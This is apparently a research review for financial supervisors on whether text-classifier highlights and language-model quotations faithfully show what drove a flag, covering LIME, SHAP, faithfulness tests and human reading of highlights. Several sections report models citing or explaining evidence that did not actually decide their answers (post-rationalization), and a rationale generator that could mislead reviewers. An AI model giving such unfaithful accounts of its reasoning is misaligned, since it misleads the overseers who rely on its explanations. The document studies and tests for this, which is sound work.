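LIME and SHAP both deal with combinations by removing several pieces at once. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many versions of a text with random pieces missing and scores each one. It then looks for a simple formula that roughly reproduces the scores. If $z_i$ is 1 when piece $i$ is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

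$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big[f(z) - \big(w_0 + \textstyle\sum_i w_i z_i\big)\Big]^2$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ makes versions close to the original count for more, and the highlight marks the pieces with the largest weights. LIME often needs thousands of versions. Because it draws them at random, running it twice on the same passage can mark different words. Tan and Kok point out that the result also depends on which versions count as close. Since the formula only adds up separate effects, it can't represent that either S2 or S5 would be enough.

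SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds a piece to every possible combination of the others and averages the change in score:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ pieces and $S$ is a combination that leaves out piece $i$. We can see how this handles repetition by keeping S1, S3 and S4 in place and sharing the credit between S2 and S5. Adding S2 raises the score by 0.41 when S5 is absent and by 0.02 when it is present, so the average for S2 is 0.215. The average for S5 is 0.205. The two averages add up to the full 0.42, and both sentences would now appear in the highlight.

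This fairer division is expensive because an exact calculation has to score every combination.

| Unit in the four-sentence passage | Runs for occlusion | Runs for exact SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Word (37) | 38 | About 137 billion |
| Sentence (4) | 5 | 16 |
| Whole paragraph (1) | 2 | 2 |

Practical versions of SHAP test only a sample of the combinations, so their values are estimates. Tan and Kok object more broadly to both methods because removing words often produces nonsense, and a classifier's response to nonsense may reveal little about how it handles real prose, so they prefer attention. Their objection is weaker when the program removes whole sentences, because the remaining text usually still reads like a company report.

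### Selecting first and classifying only the selection

A different approach is to choose the highlight first and hide the rest of the text from the classifier. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two models to do this together. The first, the generator, selects some words. The second, the encoder, predicts the label from those words alone. Training aims to minimise

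$$\|\text{enc}(z,x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where $x$ is the text, $y$ is the correct label and $z_t$ is 1 if the generator selects word $t$. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises long selections and the third penalises scattered ones. Selecting "may return unsold goods" from S2 costs $4\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, because the selection has four words and one start and one end. Selecting "increase", "distributors", "return" and "goods" costs $4\lambda_1 + 8\lambda_2$.

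Nobody has to mark the right words for training. The generator tries out selections at random, and training makes the successful ones more likely. According to *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which builds on the same design, the estimates guiding training may vary a lot because there are so many possible selections. Once trained, the system takes little computation to run because each model needs only one pass, though the generator still has to process the whole text.

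Lei and colleagues tested their system on beer reviews that rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For appearance, about 96% of the words it selected came from sentences that people had labelled as describing appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model that selected a similar share of the text. This result is weak evidence of how well the system would work on annual reports, because beer reviewers often describe each quality in its own sentence, while evidence of misstatement may be spread across a sales discussion and a note many pages later.

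A reviewer can be sure that the encoder received only the highlighted words. But Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this doesn't explain how the classifier used them. If the generator selects S2 and S3, the encoder may still ignore S3.

The generator can also make part of the decision, because its input is the whole text. It could learn to select S3 whenever wording elsewhere suggests overstated revenue, and the encoder could learn to treat the selection of S3 as a sign of overstated revenue. The reviewer would then see exactly the text the encoder received but be misled about which wording led to the warning.

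### Quotations from a large language model

A large language model can choose which words to highlight by quoting them from the passage. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) describes the main ways a model can mark text. It can copy out the whole text with tags around the relevant words, give the positions where those words start and end, or copy only those words.

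In tests on four tasks, including finding names and translation errors, tagging was the most reliable method, but copying only the relevant words was competitive and needed less output. Tagging an annual report would mean generating the whole report again. Giving character positions takes very little output, but models count characters badly. Copying short quotations is therefore the practical choice for long reports, even though models sometimes correct spelling or capitals as they copy.

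#### Checking that the words occur in the document

The text search that catches made-up quotations can have several steps. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, use similar checks, which a supervisor could combine like this:

1. Search for an exact match.
2. If there isn't one, remove differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and quotation marks, then search again.
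3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, check that the pieces on either side occur in the same order in the source.
4. If this also fails, look for the most similar stretch of text and accept it only above a set level of similarity.

The last step can miss serious errors. "Distributors that may not return unsold goods" means the opposite of the wording of S2, but the two are about 95% similar on a common measure that counts added and deleted characters. The screen should therefore show the company's original words, not the model's version. An ellipsis can also hide a "not", so the reviewer needs to see the omitted text.

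Repeated phrases are also hard to locate. "Revenue rose 18%" might appear in the chair's letter, the management commentary and the notes, and a text search can't determine which occurrence the model quoted. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues, 2026) gives each matched quotation a numbered tag in the source, so that later steps refer to a fixed place. The tags keep the record consistent but don't help if the first match was to the wrong place.

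LogitMatch, a method from Semin and colleagues, prevents copying errors by restricting the model while it writes a quotation, so that each new piece of text must continue a stretch of the original. This requires control over how the model generates text, which again rules out many rented models. The model can also still copy an irrelevant sentence word for word.

#### How well models quote

The newest detailed test suggests that large models now copy text accurately but often quote too little. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 questions about medical guidelines and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation. Another language model judged whether the quotations supported the whole claim, and its judgements closely matched two of the researchers' judgements on a sample of 70.

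| Model | Quotations found in the source | Claims with full support from matching quotations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 24.9% |

Most of the shortfall came from claims that added a detail missing from the quotation. Claude Opus 5, for example, recommended aspirin in pregnancy "from 12 weeks' gestation" and quoted a sentence that recommended aspirin but didn't mention 12 weeks. The evidence was often elsewhere in the sections the model had read. When the judge searched those sections for the missing support, Claude Opus 5's figure rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

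A reviewer could face the same problem if a model claimed that the distributors' right of return had inflated revenue but quoted only "may return unsold goods", which supports the right of return but not the inflated revenue. The medical questions were probably also easier than supervisory work, because the researchers had GPT-4o mini generate them from guideline sections that contained the answers.

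Older and smaller models copied much less reliably. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, tested open models on 186 Czech and Slovak claims paired with source texts. The worst, Mixtral, produced invalid output for 61.8% of them, often because its quotations didn't occur in the text. People also disagreed about what to mark. Two annotators' selections had an average overlap score of only 48 out of 100, so a highlight that scores low against one person's selection isn't necessarily bad.

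A specialised model may choose words better than a much larger general one. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters to mark the words in research papers that answer a question. It scored 53.6 for overlap with experts' selections, while the best large language model they tested scored 48.7. The smaller model labels words already in the text, so it can't misquote them, but its moderate score shows that its highlights can still cover too much or too little.

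#### What happens in long documents

The two models tested in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reliably identified relevant documents but were much worse at locating the exact evidence in them.

Length itself also causes errors. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (word fragments), the larger being roughly 95,000 English words. At the longer length, accuracy fell from 95% to 90% for DeepSeek V3.1, the best model at that length, and by almost 28 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B. The study tested answers rather than quotations, but a model that misses a fact in a long report can't quote it either.

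A supervisor can split a report into overlapping sections and match each quotation to its place in the full document, as *Attributable by Construction* does. Splitting shortens each input, but it can separate S2 from the note on returns.

These systems are hard to compare because the same fact can appear in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) rescored 91 systems on 200 questions, accepting equivalent quotations where the original test had accepted only one. A version of Qwen2.5-32B moved from 30th place to 9th. A supervisor testing a tool on annual reports would need to list every place where a company states the relevant fact, or the test would mark some good highlights as wrong.

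#### Why a matching quotation may not be the reason

A model could answer "yes" for the invented passage because of the covenant breach in S3 but quote S2 instead, and the quotation would still pass the matching check.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation can support a statement without having influenced it. They call this post-rationalization, and found that up to 57% of citations in their experiments were post-rationalized.

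Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models with an added control. They had a model answer questions from five passages and cite its sources. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

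The base model cited the passages containing the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. In the control, which left out the planted words, it almost never cited those passages for the same claims. Similar wording can therefore lead a model to cite a passage that has little to do with the question. The experiment used short passages and models with 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often a current model would do this with an annual report.

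A model's written explanation of its answer can also leave out something that decided the answer. In an example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adding the word "grayish" changed its answer from "neutral" with 99.8% confidence to "entailment" with 93.8% confidence, but its explanation didn't mention the word.

Such explanations still carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

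*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to improve explanations by training models to name the word that an attribution method picks as most influential. If that method misses a repeated warning, as occlusion missed S2 and S5, the model will learn to leave it out too.

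## Testing whether a highlight shows what the model used

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a highlight shows what the model relied on, and *plausibility* is how much it looks like a good reason to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two and that doing so is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario".

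A reviewer can be misled in the same way. Suppose the invented passage also names the company, and the classifier has learned from one bad year to treat that name as a sign of risk. If the screen marks the name, the reviewer can spot the fault and report it. But if it marks S2, the sentence about returnable goods, the reviewer sees a sensible reason and may take the flag as a second opinion that the revenue looks doubtful. S2 is still worth reading, but it didn't affect the model's score, and the fault in the classifier goes unnoticed and uncorrected.

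Reviewers can't tell whether a highlight shows what the model used just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. Better decisions by users don't prove that highlights are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because the odd highlights would lead them to reject wrong answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Testing faithfulness requires changing the text and measuring how the score responds.

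### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for this, along with seven sets of texts on which to compare methods. If $m(x)$ is the classifier score for the full text $x$ and $r$ is the highlight, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it takes away much of what raised the score. It should also have low sufficiency, because the highlight alone should score nearly as high as the full text. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower number means the highlight is closer to being sufficient.

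The invented passage scores 0.82 in full.

| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score of highlight alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2, distributors may return goods | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| S3, lenders waived a covenant breach | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The model relied mainly on S2, which alone would still pass the 0.70 threshold, while S3 alone would score only half the threshold. A reviewer might still find S3 more alarming, since a breach of a loan agreement sounds worse than a right of return. If the screen marked S3, the reviewer could focus on the loan agreements and never ask about the distributors.

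The scores need a baseline. The average drop from removing one of the four sentences is 0.13, so S3 does slightly worse on comprehensiveness than a sentence picked at random. The scores also depend on the highlight's length, since a highlight covering the whole passage would have a perfect sufficiency of zero but be useless. DeYoung and colleagues therefore tested the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in each method's ranking, averaged the results, and did the same for random rankings.

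A good highlight can have low comprehensiveness when another sentence repeats its information. If the passage also included S5, which repeats the point about returns, S2 would have a comprehensiveness of only 0.02, even though it still scores 0.74 alone. Low comprehensiveness with good sufficiency is therefore a reason to look for a second sentence with the same information before rejecting the highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of problem to the assumption behind highlights that each part of a text contributes independently to the decision.

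The method used to choose the highlight can also bias the test. For a single sentence, comprehensiveness and occlusion both measure how much the model's score drops when the sentence is removed, so a tool that highlights the sentence with the largest drop is bound to do well on comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is a more independent check on such a tool.

### The objection about unnatural text

Both scores depend on how the classifier handles incomplete text, so Tan and Kok's objection to LIME and SHAP applies here too. S2 on its own begins with "The increase" without specifying what increased, so a low score could occur because the fragment is unusual rather than because information is missing.

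Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this objection more precisely in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that removing the words caused this particular model's score to fall. But people expect an importance value to reflect what the model learned from its training data, and a model's response to unfamiliar text depends partly on chance factors such as the random values its weights started with.

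Suppose someone trains a model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker. The model never saw the marker in training, so it can't have learned a sensible score for the marker, but every importance value depends on that score.

As a remedy, they added an incomplete copy of each training text, with the same label and between 5% and 50% of the words. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and the models handled missing words much better. That loss of accuracy seems small for a supervisor that trains its own classifier. A supervisor renting a large language model usually can't use this method, and the method doesn't fully remove the influence of chance.

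Hase and colleagues also discuss other researchers' replies to the objection. One is to retrain the model on texts with the important words removed and see whether it gets worse, but this evaluates a large set of highlights together and can't check a single flag. Another is to train a separate model for the test, but that model may not rely on the same words as the one in use. A third is to fill each gap with various plausible words and average the scores, so that the model always receives text close to ordinary prose.

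Working with whole sentences weakens the objection that the edited text is unnatural, but more for comprehensiveness than for sufficiency, because the sufficiency test leaves only one sentence. If the two scores disagree about a highlight, unnatural text is more likely to explain a bad sufficiency score than a bad comprehensiveness score.

Hase and colleagues also compared established methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, with random search, which tries random selections of words and keeps the best. With the same computing budget, only a new search method they developed consistently beat random search. A tool's highlights are therefore not reliable just because they come from a well-known method.

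### The dispute over attention

Tan and Kok chose attention weights for their models of company risk, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such weights are faithful.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested mostly recurrent networks, an older type of language model that processes words in order. Neither expectation held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on film reviews. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other.

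In one negative review, the model gave a large weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. A reader who saw the second set might conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of "was".

The correlations were much higher in simpler models that didn't mix information between words, which suggests why attention can mislead. By the time a recurrent network assigns a weight to "return", the vector for that word also contains information from the words around it, so the screen may highlight "return" more because of "unsold" than because of "return" itself.

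Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text without changing the rest of the model, so no trained model had produced the new weights. Film reviews in the data averaged 179 words, so many different sets of weights could lead to the same single-number output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

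They then tried to train complete models that gave the same predictions with different attention weights. This was harder, but it worked to some extent on several tasks. To test whether the original weights were informative, they used them in a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, although on one medical task the alternative weights worked just as well.

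Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They said their results should make people cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation, so a supervisor can't assume that an attention highlight is faithful.

The results from DeYoung and colleagues show how much the two qualities can differ. In the table, "match with human marks" measures how highly a method ranked the words that people had marked as evidence. Higher scores are better in both columns.

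| Task and method | Match with human marks | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Medical trials, attention | 0.506 | −0.002 |
| Medical trials, gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| Medical trials, LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Medical trials, random | 0.014 | −0.001 |
| Film reviews, attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Film reviews, gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Film reviews, random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

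On medical trials, attention was far better than the other methods at finding the words people had marked, but removing the words it chose changed the classifier's output no more than removing random ones. The classifier for that task was poor, which makes the result less reliable. However, attention had lower comprehensiveness than gradients or LIME on all seven datasets, including film reviews, where the classifier was very accurate.

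Later researchers have tried to improve attention or avoid relying on it. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that attention weights multiplied by their gradients were better than attention weights alone at predicting which words mattered. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers care so much about whether attention is faithful when other measures of importance already exist. According to an overview cited in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the value of attention depends heavily on the task.

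*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from a language model instructed not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, average attention to it in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way, so no one could have told from these weights which outputs broke the rule.

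### Human markings as a yardstick

A common way to test highlights is to ask experts to mark the important passages and measure how much the tool's highlights overlap with them. This measures plausibility, because the experts mark what would persuade them, and the model may have relied on something else. If three examiners and the tool all marked S2, the overlap would be perfect even if the score had come from the company's name.

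Human markings are also least useful when a flag is wrong. An expert may find nothing in a false alarm worth marking, but the reviewer still needs to know what the model based its score on. Sen, Samory and colleagues note in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* that comparisons with human markings tend to leave out wrong predictions.

They also give an example of how overlap can mislead. Suppose a person marks "not", "too" and "bad" as the reason "He's not too bad" is positive. One tool marks "not" and "bad", and another marks "too" and "bad". Both match two of the three words, but the second leaves out the word that makes the sentence positive. In a company report, "may" in "may return unsold goods" could matter just as much.

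The evidence on whether people mark the same words is mixed. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that agreement is often low, even among people who agree on the label, and that it depends heavily on the instructions. Someone asked to mark every relevant word will mark more than someone asked to mark just enough to justify the label. DeYoung and colleagues found higher agreement on six datasets, with Cohen's kappa from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, for some datasets they compared each person with a majority vote that included that person, which makes agreement look higher.

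Human markings can still help a supervisor find a classifier that has learned a shortcut. If examiners mark sentences about revenue and the tool keeps marking company names, the mismatch should be investigated. But close overlap between the tool's highlights and the examiners' markings can't rule out a shortcut, because the highlights may not show what the model used.

#### Training a model on human reasons

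Strout and colleagues tested whether a model trained on human-marked sentences gave better explanations than one using ordinary attention. They showed crowd workers two copies of a film review, each with three sentences highlighted, and asked which highlights better supported the label. Across 166 reviews, the workers preferred the highlights from the model trained on human markings in 43% and those from the attention model in 20%, and rated the two equal in 36%. In a separate comparison, they preferred the attention model's sentences to random ones by 57% to 16%.

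So training on human markings improved only the plausibility of the explanations. The workers couldn't see what either model had relied on, and they saw only reviews that both models had classified correctly. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may produce highlights that resemble human reasons without representing its own behaviour.

The wrongly classified reviews are more worrying for a supervisor. In these, the model trained on human markings tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, while the attention model highlighted more sentences that supported the correct label. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion, but if most flags are false alarms, a tool that finds persuasive support for each of them could make the reviewer's job harder.

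### Whether a language model's stated reasons match its answers

A large language model can explain its answers fluently, so its reasons are usually plausible. Consob has warned that these reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations. The 2025 experiment with the word "grayish" and Khan and Bhuyan's 2026 experiment with planted words both give that warning some support. Explanations can still help other models predict a model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that any particular reason is true.

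A more direct check is to edit the evidence the model cited and ask the question again. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this kind of edit in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* to study decisions under explicit rules, such as contract reviews and eligibility checks. They changed one piece of evidence, kept the rest of the case and the rule fixed, and recorded whether the correct decision changed. As controls, they also paraphrased evidence and added irrelevant text, since neither should alter a decision.

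If the model relied on S2 when it flagged the invented passage, their edits, adapted to that passage, should give these results.

| Edit to the passage | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove S2 | Falls |
| Change S2 to "distributors that cannot return unsold goods" | Falls |
| Change S2 to "distributors that may return 1% of unsold goods" | Falls somewhat |
| Change S2 to "distributors that have returned most of the goods" | Rises |
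| Change S2 to "distributors that may send back goods they have not sold" | Stays about the same |
| Add "The group moved to a new office in June" | Stays about the same |

A company could have written most of these versions, so the objection about unnatural text is much weaker here. The edits also test more than removal does. If the score stays high after "may" becomes "cannot", the classifier is probably reacting to the words "return" and "unsold" regardless of what the company says about them.

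A score that doesn't change is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. If the applicant has no job, correcting a mistake about residency won't change the rejection. Similarly, a language model might still answer "yes" after an edit to S2 because the covenant breach in S3 is enough by itself to produce that answer. The tester would need to edit S3 alone, then S2 and S3 together. Language models can also give different answers to identical questions, so the tester would need to run each version several times.

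Asking a model which evidence matters is unreliable, though it would be quicker than editing the evidence and rerunning the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to judge whether changing a given piece of evidence could change the decision. It beat all six alternatives but was right 68% of the time, a modest result for a yes-or-no question. Because the study derived the correct decisions from the rules, it tested whether models recognise what *should* change a decision, not whether their stated reasons match what changed their own answers. A supervisor has to make the edits and rerun its own model to find that out.

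### Tests to run before deployment

A supervisor could start with 200 flags from a trial on recent filings, including the false alarms in their usual proportion. For each flag, it would calculate the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the highlight and of 20 random selections of the same length. That takes 43 classifier runs per flag, or 8,600 in total, and no examiner has to mark anything.

The most useful result is the share of flags on which the highlight clearly beats the random selections, because an average can hide many failures. If 180 of the 200 pass, the true rate is probably between about 86% and 94%. The supervisor should also separate the results by type of document. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method can be faithful enough for some inputs and not for others, so highlights might be reliable enough for short risk factors but not for long notes to the accounts.

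The edits in the table take more work. A language model can draft them, as one did for Zhang and colleagues, but a person should check that each edit changes only the intended fact. Thirty or forty flags would be a reasonable start. The paraphrases are especially useful because the highlight should stay on the same fact when only the wording changes.

If the supervisor trains its own classifier, it can train a second copy from a different random start and compare the highlights. Any differences would show how much of what the reviewer sees depends on chance. They wouldn't prove that either set of highlights is unfaithful, because the two copies may have learned to rely on different sentences.

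Staff can also train a test copy of the model with a planted shortcut. They could add a meaningless code word to the training passages labelled as risky, check that the word raises the score, and see whether the highlights mark it. This is one of the few tests in which the tester knows what the model relied on. If the highlights mark sensible sentences about revenue but not the code word, they would probably miss a real shortcut too.

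Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, so the supervisor should decide before seeing the results how many failures it will accept. It should also repeat the tests whenever it retrains the classifier or the supplier changes the model.

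## How non-specialists read highlights and when their trust is justified

A highlight can show exactly what the classifier relied on and still mislead the reviewer, who has to work out what the colour means and how much weight to give it. Most research on how people interpret highlights used crowd workers reading film reviews, other online reviews or Wikipedia sentences, so it is only indirect evidence of how examiners would interpret them in annual reports.

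### Trust that follows reliability

Trust in a tool is justified only if it is caused by the tool's reliability, so that it would rise if the tool became more reliable and fall if it became less reliable. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call this *warranted trust* in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. The model may well be good, since a developer with a large budget can pay for both a good model and a polished interface. But the user's trust is unwarranted even then, because it would stay the same if the model's predictions got worse.

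Other researchers compare levels of trust instead of looking for the cause. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as appropriate when a person's belief about how trustworthy a system is matches the truth. A reviewer could meet that standard by luck, without knowing which flags to believe. For example, if one flag in seven deserves follow-up, a reviewer who picks one in seven at random has the right overall level of trust. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell when it is right and when it is wrong.

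People can like an explanation or feel confident in a model without their trust being justified. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. They also argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing useful, because those people lose nothing if the model is wrong.

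One proposed test of whether trust is justified is to measure it, change the model's quality and measure it again. A supervisor could give one group of reviewers flags from the real classifier and another group flags from a deliberately weakened one, on identical screens. Suppose half of the real classifier's flags deserve follow-up, but only a tenth of the weakened one's do. If one group follows up 60% of its flags and the other 58%, the reviewers' trust comes from something other than the classifier's reliability.

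### How readers judge the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people judge a word's importance by its shading alone. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. Darker red supposedly meant that a word had mattered more to a model judging whether the review was positive or negative. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, which let the researchers separate the effect of colour from the effects of the words themselves.

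Colour had by far the largest effect, so the workers mostly understood the display. But other features also changed their ratings:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Longer words had larger coloured boxes.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- The same shade got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, as if the workers were partly rating what mattered to them.
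- Ratings crept up over the 150 sentences.

Schuff and colleagues then repeated the study twice, once with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and once with 60 people and real importance scores from integrated gradients. Only the word-length distortion appeared in all three studies. If a screen gave "covenant" and "may" the same shade in the invented passage, reviewers would probably see "covenant" as more important because it is longer, even though "may" changes the meaning of S2.

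The workers' comments show how their own opinions affected the ratings. One worker rated a red full stop only 3 because they didn't see why punctuation would matter. An examiner might dismiss a highlighted company name for the same reason, even though that highlight would be the best clue that the classifier had learned a shortcut.

A word's shading can also change how important the next word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 crowd workers to rate words in Wikipedia sentences. When the shades were random, a dark word could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York". A dark neighbour outside the phrase had the opposite effect. These neighbour effects changed when the researchers used real SHAP values, so designers can't rely on the details. The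 word-length effect appeared again with the real values.

#### Two attempted corrections

The 60 people in the third study by Schuff and colleagues also tried two other displays. One replaced the shading with bars of the same width for every word, and the effect of word length disappeared. The other used data from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened them. This removed the upward drift over time but replaced the word-length distortion with a new one. Neither display removed most of the other distortions.

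There is no correct rating to compare people's answers with, so the experiments can't show how far off a typical reader is. They also didn't test whether the distortions change anyone's decision.

### A highlighted sentence can be true and lawful

People mark text for many reasons, such as to remember it, summarise it or flag a contradiction. An examiner who marks errors in red may take a red sentence on the screen as an error. Under the heading "revenue may be overstated", a reviewer could easily conclude that S2, the sentence about returnable goods, is false or that the company broke the rules by writing it. The highlight shows only that S2 raised the score, and an honest company would have written the same sentence.

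The closest evidence on this kind of misreading comes from medical predictions. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) studied 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it gave enough information to assess and another that it didn't, for which the right answer was "cannot infer".

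One explanation tested by Xuan and colleagues ranked health measures by their overall importance to the model. It didn't show the direction of each measure's effect, so readers couldn't tell from it whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The study found that people most readily over-interpreted the explanations they understood best, including this ranking. Those who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

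The statistical results are weaker than that summary suggests. People did worse on the "cannot infer" statements with the ranking than with a description of the model's structure, but the difference wasn't significant. They did significantly better with explanations of which changes would alter the prediction. None of the explanations was a text highlight, so the study makes the misreading of S2 plausible but doesn't show how common it would be. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly, which can be done in one line on a screen.

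### What to put on the screen

#### Words or sentences

According to *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), highlighted sentences give context, while highlighted words are easier to understand at a glance. *More Than Words* (2021) compared the two by having crowd workers label two sets of texts, with highlights covering 10% of each text. The workers did better with sentences than with words on both sets, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On film reviews, they did worse with either kind of highlight than with none.

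In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), 56.2% of participants preferred a mixture of levels and 43.8% preferred sentences alone. That difference could easily be chance, so preferences don't show which is better either. Highlighting whole sentences still seems the safer default for company reports, because it leaves no shading of individual words for readers to misjudge.

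#### Shades and surrounding text

Unlike a single colour, graded colour can show that S2 affected the score far more than S3, the covenant breach. But people judge shades relative to one another, so if the program makes the top sentence in every passage dark red, a sentence that hardly matters can look alarming. A fixed scale with two or three labelled steps would avoid this. None of these experiments compared graded with single-colour highlights, so this is a judgement about design.

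They also didn't vary how much surrounding text people saw. Surrounding text would help in this example, since S2 makes little sense without S1. A link to the note on returns would probably help more, because that note could clear the company.

#### A reason in plain language

Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) saw explanations of an AI system that identified fake reviews. Most disliked word highlights. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights" explaining why they were relevant, and several suggested combining written explanations with selective highlighting. These opinions don't show that a note improves decisions.

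*Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets of explanations, points out that free text can include information from outside the passage. A note can therefore add information that a highlight cannot, which in the example would be the accounting reason why a right of return affects revenue.

However, the note and the highlight may not match. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people who both marked words and wrote reasons mentioned only 57% of the marked words in their reasons, on average. A reason written by a language model may also not be why the model raised the flag. For common risks, it would be safer to have an accountant write one standard reason per risk label and to present it as background.

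#### Confidence and past precision

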